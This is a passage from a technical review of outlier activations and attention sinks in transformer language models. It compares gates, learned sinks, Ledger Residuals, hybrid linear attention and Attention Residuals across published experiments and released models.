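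*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the Chinese laboratory StepFun, compares the two replacements in a mixture-of-experts model with 100 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active. Three of every four layers had an attention window of 512 tokens. The model with one gate per head averaged 64.4 on six benchmarks and scored higher on all six than the model with learned sinks, which averaged 62.5. This is the largest controlled comparison of replacements in this section, but it didn't include a model with ordinary attention, so it can't show whether either replacement improves on it.

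### What released models can and can't show

Developers have now built both designs into large open-weight models. GPT-OSS, MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek-V4 have learned sinks, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash have gates. StepFun trained its 196-billion-parameter model on 17.2 trillion tokens with a single brief loss spike, although it credits an improved optimizer and close monitoring for much of that stability. Gates evidently work at commercial scale. But each of these models also differs from its predecessors in data, layout and optimizer, so its success doesn't show what effect having fewer outliers had.

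The survey by Chen and colleagues has the same limitation. Within a model family, peak activations usually grow with size, but they differ much more between generations. Among Qwen models of about 30 billion parameters, the peak rose from 30,848 in Qwen2.5 to 35,328 in Qwen3, then fell to roughly 1,850 in Qwen3.5. In Google's Gemma models, by contrast, it rose from about 158,000 in Gemma-2-27B to 696,320 in Gemma-3-27B.

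Later training changes the peaks much less. In Ling-mini, they rose from 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion, unlike in the small models where McClendon and colleagues saw a decline. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 to follow instructions left the peak almost unchanged in the models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but lowered it by about 30 percent in the 32-billion-parameter model.

Gates may not explain the fall in Qwen3.5, even though Alibaba had introduced them in Qwen3-Next shortly before. Chen and colleagues don't claim that they do, and one of their other comparisons is a reason for caution. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model from the generation before gates, peaks at 1,512, 23 times lower than the dense Qwen3-32B. That gap between two ungated models is larger than the 19-fold drop from Qwen3-32B to Qwen3.5-27B.

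## Does the function reappear elsewhere when the outliers go?

Suppressing outliers sacrifices nothing if the network does the same job somewhere else. The success of gated models suggests that this can happen, but a gate can also do things an outlier can't. A closer test provides exactly what the outlier supplied in another part of the model, then checks whether the model comes to depend on it.

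Gu and colleagues ran such a test on attention sinks by giving the attention heads learned keys that compete with the real tokens for attention. In one version the learned key had no value, so attention to it added nothing to the output. The sink moved from the first token to the learned key, no massive activations formed, and the model performed about as well as an ordinary one. A learned value without a key had no effect on the sink.

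The GPT-2 experiment by Sun, Chen and colleagues lacked this control. Like the results of An and colleagues, the control indicates that the models could do without the constant.

The models also came to depend on the learned keys and values. When Gu and colleagues removed them from trained models, performance dropped significantly, and the first token did not become a sink again. A learned token placed before the text also took over the sink, but it developed massive activations, so the outliers in that model had only changed position. When all the heads shared one learned key and value, the sink tended to return to the first token.

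### A separate stream for the answer

Vemula tested a different idea about what outliers are for. An ordinary residual stream holds both intermediate work and the answer that the output layer reads. Outliers might be a makeshift solution to the conflict between these two uses, providing a place in the stream that stays stable even though every block can write to the stream. If so, they should disappear from the answer once it has its own stream.

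Vemula's design, Ledger Residuals, gives each token a scratch stream $D$ and a protected stream $C$. Block $f_\ell$ reads mostly from the scratch stream:

$$y_\ell = f_\ell\big(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(D_{\ell-1} + \lambda_\ell \odot C_{\ell-1})\big),$$

where $\lambda_\ell$ is a small learned weight. The two streams then change by

$$D_\ell = D_{\ell-1} - \beta^{e}_\ell \odot (k_\ell^{\top} D_{\ell-1})\,k_\ell + \beta^{w}_\ell \odot g(y_\ell), \qquad C_\ell = C_{\ell-1} + c_\ell\,P(D_\ell).$$

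The first update erases whatever lies along a learned direction $k_\ell$ and then writes the block's output, with $\beta^e_\ell$ and $\beta^w_\ell$ controlling how much it erases and writes. The second update adds a copy of the scratch stream to the protected stream through a gate $c_\ell$. The learned maps $g$ and $P$ initially change nothing. Blocks can add to $C$ but never erase it, and by the end of training the output layer reads only $C$.

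Vemula trained models with 160 and 290 million parameters. One control was an ordinary transformer, and another normalized the queries and keys inside attention, which earlier work had found to reduce outliers. The table gives results for the larger models. The size ratio is the average magnitude of the largest dimension divided by that of the median dimension. First-token concentration is the largest dimension's magnitude at the first token divided by its average over all tokens.

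| Model | Stream | Size ratio | First-token concentration | Layers with the same leading dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Residual | 28.3 | 1.01 | 92% |
| Normalized queries and keys | Residual | 6.8 | 0.13 | 50% |
| Ledger | Protected | 7.0 | 3.36 | 58% |
| Ledger | Scratch | 17.8 | 2.63 | 50% |
| Ledger, stronger penalty | Protected | 6.3 | 4.69 | 96% |

At 160 million parameters, the protected stream again had an outlier, with a size ratio of 13 and a concentration of 3.04. Vemula made the penalty for adding to the protected stream six times stronger (last row of the table), thinking this might prevent a persistent outlier, but concentration rose. Vemula concludes that the model rebuilds the feature wherever its answer is read from, and takes this as evidence that outliers are functional.

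The result counts against the idea that outliers exist because one stream has two roles, but it is much weaker evidence that the model needs them. Ledger keeps softmax attention and RMSNorm, the two parts that most accounts hold responsible for outliers, so an outlier in the scratch stream is unsurprising. The protected stream receives copies of the scratch stream through a map, $P$, that initially sends each dimension to itself. Dimension 22 is the largest in both streams, so the protected stream's outlier may have been copied from the scratch stream. Starting $P$ as a random rotation would help show whether the protected stream copies the outlier or rebuilds it.

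The outlier's possible role in the protected stream is also unclear. Vemula suggests that it serves as an attention sink and a bias term, but the output layer processes each token separately. So apart from the small amount that blocks read back through $\lambda_\ell$, an outlier at the first token in that stream can directly affect only the prediction of the second token.

The ordinary model in Vemula's experiment has a first-token concentration of 1.01, so its leading dimension is an outlier dimension that is not concentrated on the first token. This differs from the massive activations found in LLaMA2-7B. In a text of 1,000 tokens, that model's largest activation would have a concentration of about 930 if the other tokens had median-sized values in its dimension. Since the ordinary model has no such first-token outlier, the Ledger model had none to rebuild.

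Multiplying the size ratio by the concentration gives a rough size for the leading dimension at the first token, about 29 times the median in the ordinary model and 24 times in the protected stream. The outlier is more concentrated at the first token in the protected stream mainly because it shrank at the other tokens.

The stronger penalty raises this figure to about 30, a modest increase measured in one training run. A simpler explanation for the longer persistence is that if blocks rarely add to the protected stream, its contents change little from layer to layer, so the same dimension stays the largest.

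The control model with normalized queries and keys is the main problem for Vemula's interpretation. Its leading dimension was about an eighth as large at the first token as on average, yet its perplexity was in the same range as the other models', and nothing in the results suggests that losing the outlier hurt it. But Vemula tracked only the leading dimension, so a smaller first-token outlier could have survived in another.

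However, the experiment could have missed a small benefit of outliers. Perplexities at 290 million parameters ranged from 55.4 to 57.7, a spread of 0.04 in loss, which is larger than most reported effects of suppression. The 160-million-parameter models reached a lower perplexity, about 41, so the larger models were probably undertrained, although Vemula describes them as trained to convergence. Storing the weights in 4 bits raised every model's perplexity by about 1.3 percent, but the test kept activations at full precision, where outliers would do no harm.

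### What survives in released models

Qiu and colleagues compared four released models that handle attention in different ways. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3 have no built-in replacement for the attention sink.

| Model | Replacement in attention | Sink at the first token | Massive activations | Outlier dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | None | Strong | Dimensions 1423 and 1806 | Dimension 1423 |
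| DeepSeek-V3 | None | Present | Present | Present |
| Qwen3-Next | Gate | Weak | None | Dimension 1572 |
| GPT-OSS | Learned sink | None | None reported | Present |

The GPT-OSS row is doubtful because Chen and colleagues measured a huge peak in gpt-oss-20b. The Qwen3-Next row is clearer. A gate can apparently take over the first token's role in attention, but outlier dimensions remain. If those dimensions have a function, it is probably a different one, such as setting the scale of other features.

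Comparisons of released models can't establish this on their own, because the models differ in too many ways. Qwen3-Next, for example, also uses linear attention in many of its layers. Linear attention replaces softmax with a fixed-size running summary of the text, so computation grows more slowly as the text gets longer. Either change could have removed the model's massive activations.

Qiu and colleagues' own 2-billion-parameter models are better evidence because they shared a training setup. The largest activation was 6,000 with softmax attention, 1,800 in a hybrid that mixed softmax and linear attention, and 510 with linear attention alone. Adding a gate to the hybrid lowered its largest activation to 1,100. Outlier dimensions persisted even in the model with no softmax attention, so they can't depend on attention sinks.

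### Losing the outlier and keeping the sink

*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, a theoretical paper from ICML 2026, offers an explanation of how learned keys and values, gates and normalization can remove massive activations while largely preserving sinks. The theory holds that massive activations keep the sink token's content from leaking into other tokens. If so, any other mechanism that does this should make them unnecessary, but the heads' attention weight would still have to go somewhere.

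Several earlier results are consistent with this. The V-scale method in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* shrinks value vectors that are already short, which reduces how much the sink adds to the attention output. It weakened massive activations without weakening sinks. The normalization changes that Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested also left most of the sinks in place.

With gates, the prediction holds only for some designs. In the large experiments with gated attention, a gate on the values removed most of the average peak activation but left the first token with almost two thirds of its usual share of attention. Such a gate can shrink the sink token's value vector to near zero, as the theory requires. A separate gate on each head's output can suppress that output directly, and it removed most of the first token's share of attention as well as most of the peak. So the sink mostly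 disappears only when the gate replaces the sink's function as well as the massive activation's.

Learned keys and values preserve the sink in a looser sense. In Gu and colleagues' models, the learned keys received the attention that would otherwise have gone to the first token, so someone measuring only the first token would have concluded that the sink was gone.

### Spikes that follow softmax

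The clearest evidence that outliers return where they serve a function comes from models that mix softmax and linear attention. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, traced the first token's activations through many of these hybrids. The activations spiked just before each softmax layer and usually fell afterward.

To find out whether the softmax layer caused this, the researchers trained three 24-layer models with 340 million parameters. Each had a single softmax layer, at layer 4, 12 or 20. The spike moved with the softmax layer, although it was weak at layer 4 and strongest at layer 20. They also traced one value through a larger model. Layer 11 wrote a large number at the sink token, the softmax heads in layer 12 put much of their attention on that token, and layer 12 then canceled most of the number with an update of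 the opposite sign.

The spacing of softmax layers also determines how long the outliers last. In one family of 1.3-billion-parameter hybrids, activations between spikes averaged 18 percent of the spikes' height when every twelfth layer used softmax, and 78 percent when every third layer did. In an ordinary transformer, where every layer uses softmax, the spikes merge into the long plateau seen in LLaMA2-7B. Optimization may still determine how large outliers become, but drift in the weights alone would not explain why they rise just before the layers that can use them.

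When Su and colleagues added output gates to the softmax layers, the spikes in this pattern became much smaller but remained visible throughout training. They found the same pattern in 12 public models with up to 397 billion parameters, including gated Qwen3.5 models, in which activations between spikes averaged 14 to 24 at the sink token and about 2 to 6 at other tokens. Values that small no longer count as massive activations. They could be left over from training, or the gate may only partly replace the outliers' function.

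### Deleting and extending the spikes

The trained hybrids depend on their spikes. Across six models, zeroing the first token's four largest values before each softmax layer cut average accuracy on ten tasks from 51.6 to 29.4 percent and raised perplexity from 11.6 to 20.1. Accuracy fell only from 70.1 to 66.8 percent on everyday physical reasoning, but from 36.9 to 4.3 percent on the hardest test of finding a string planted in a long text.

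Su and colleagues also ran a control that was missing from the LLaMA2 experiments. In two of the models, they deleted the outlier values but kept RMSNorm's divisor at its original size, so the first token's ordinary features were not scaled up. Performance still fell substantially, whereas deleting four random values had almost no effect. The amplification of small features therefore does not fully explain why these models break, although later layers still receive inputs unlike those in training.

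In the reverse experiment, keeping the spikes high through the linear layers between softmax layers raised average accuracy on four retrieval tasks from 35.3 to 37.1 percent without retraining. Most of the gain came from two of the tasks, and scores on commonsense tests barely changed. Similar edits to random dimensions or to tokens that were not sinks made little difference.

This is unusual evidence that a trained model can benefit from having more of an outlier. But the method takes its values from a normal run of the same model, and nobody has shown why it works. A hybrid trained with persistent outliers from the start might not have the same advantage.

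Limiting only one source of outliers may do little to remove them. Su and colleagues trained two hybrid models, identical except that one had a smooth cap inside its feed-forward blocks, a design borrowed from the Kimi K3 model. The cap limited two factors to 4 and 25 before the block multiplied them. The first token's peak value before the softmax layers fell only from 261 to 241 with the cap, perhaps because the block's last matrix can still amplify the product.

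The capped model had slightly worse perplexity, 16.95 against 16.71, and its average on ten tasks fell from 49.4 to 44.8 percent. Nearly all of that drop came from the three planted-string tests, where scores also varied greatly across Su and colleagues' other training runs. With one run of each model and such a small change in the peak, this is poor evidence that losing outliers hurts retrieval.

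### A second softmax, across layers

Kimi K3 also uses Attention Residuals, which replace the running sum in the residual stream. Each layer instead reads a weighted average of what earlier layers produced:

$$h_\ell = \sum_{i<\ell} \alpha_{i\to\ell}\,s_i, \qquad \sum_{i<\ell}\alpha_{i\to\ell} = 1,$$

where $s_0$ is the initial vector and the other $s_i$ are the outputs of earlier layers. The weights $\alpha$ come from a softmax, so a layer can't read less in total, just as an ordinary attention head can't attend to nothing.

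Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals*, found that this design can strengthen outliers. They converted trained models to Attention Residuals and trained them further. In Llama-3.2-1B, kurtosis rose from about 3 (the value for a bell curve on their scale) to between 50 and 70 in most layers. The largest activation rose from below 5 to 28, and the first token received more attention.

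Luo and colleagues blame the second softmax, so they added 1 to the denominator, as Kaul and colleagues had done in ordinary attention. The table gives their results for the converted Llama model. The peaks in the table are higher than the 28 above because they come from a different measurement.

| Where they added 1 | Kurtosis | Largest activation | Perplexity | Perplexity in 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
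| Nowhere | 91.7 | 84.4 | 8.98 | 30.19 |
| Attention over tokens | 3.08 | 13.8 | 9.07 | 10.42 |
| Attention over tokens and over layers | 3.03 | 12.5 | 9.00 | 9.36 |

Changing ordinary attention alone removed nearly all of the outliers, even though the softmax weights over layers still had to sum to one. If that constraint produced outliers by itself, most of them should have remained. It may instead worsen the existing problem in ordinary attention. In either case, perplexity barely changed when the outliers disappeared, so a small change to softmax can apparently replace this function of the outliers too.

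The conversion itself may have contributed to the outliers. On the long-text tests in RULER, the Llama model's score fell from 0.786 to 0.500 after conversion, which suggests it had not fully adapted. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* reports the opposite effect in models trained from scratch, where adding Attention Residuals to a hybrid lowered the largest activation from 97.9 to 38.9 but did not lower attention to the first token. Those models had only about a million parameters, so neither study settles what the design does in a model the size of Kimi K3.

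### Finding the function inside the model

A function that moves may become easier or harder to find. In ordinary transformers, researchers can usually locate a sink from the token with the largest activation. Su and colleagues found that this method is less reliable in hybrids, where sink tokens rank lower in activation size and the token with the largest activation changes more often between layers. They had to identify the sink from the attention weights and follow that token through the model. Averaging activations over layers, as Qiu and colleagues do in their plots, would also dilute a spike that lasts only one layer.

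Researchers can see some traces of outliers in the weights without running any text through the model. In Qiu and colleagues' 24-billion-parameter hybrid, which already has gated attention, unusually small RMSNorm gains mark dimension 304 as the outlier dimension. In the version with PreAffine, a large learned multiplier makes dimension 1326 stand out. These values point to dimensions worth studying, but Qiu and colleagues did not delete or alter either one to confirm what it does.

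Gu and colleagues' learned keys come closer to giving the function a known location, because removing them from a trained model does measurable harm. This shows that the model depends on those keys, but not that the rest of the model has become easier to understand.

None of these studies tested whether moving the function into a gate or a learned key makes a model easier to interpret. Researchers could test this by training sparse autoencoders on matched gated and ungated models and measuring how much each autoencoder explains outside the direction that massive activations dominate. Delisle and Tan found that the usual score can hide large failures there.
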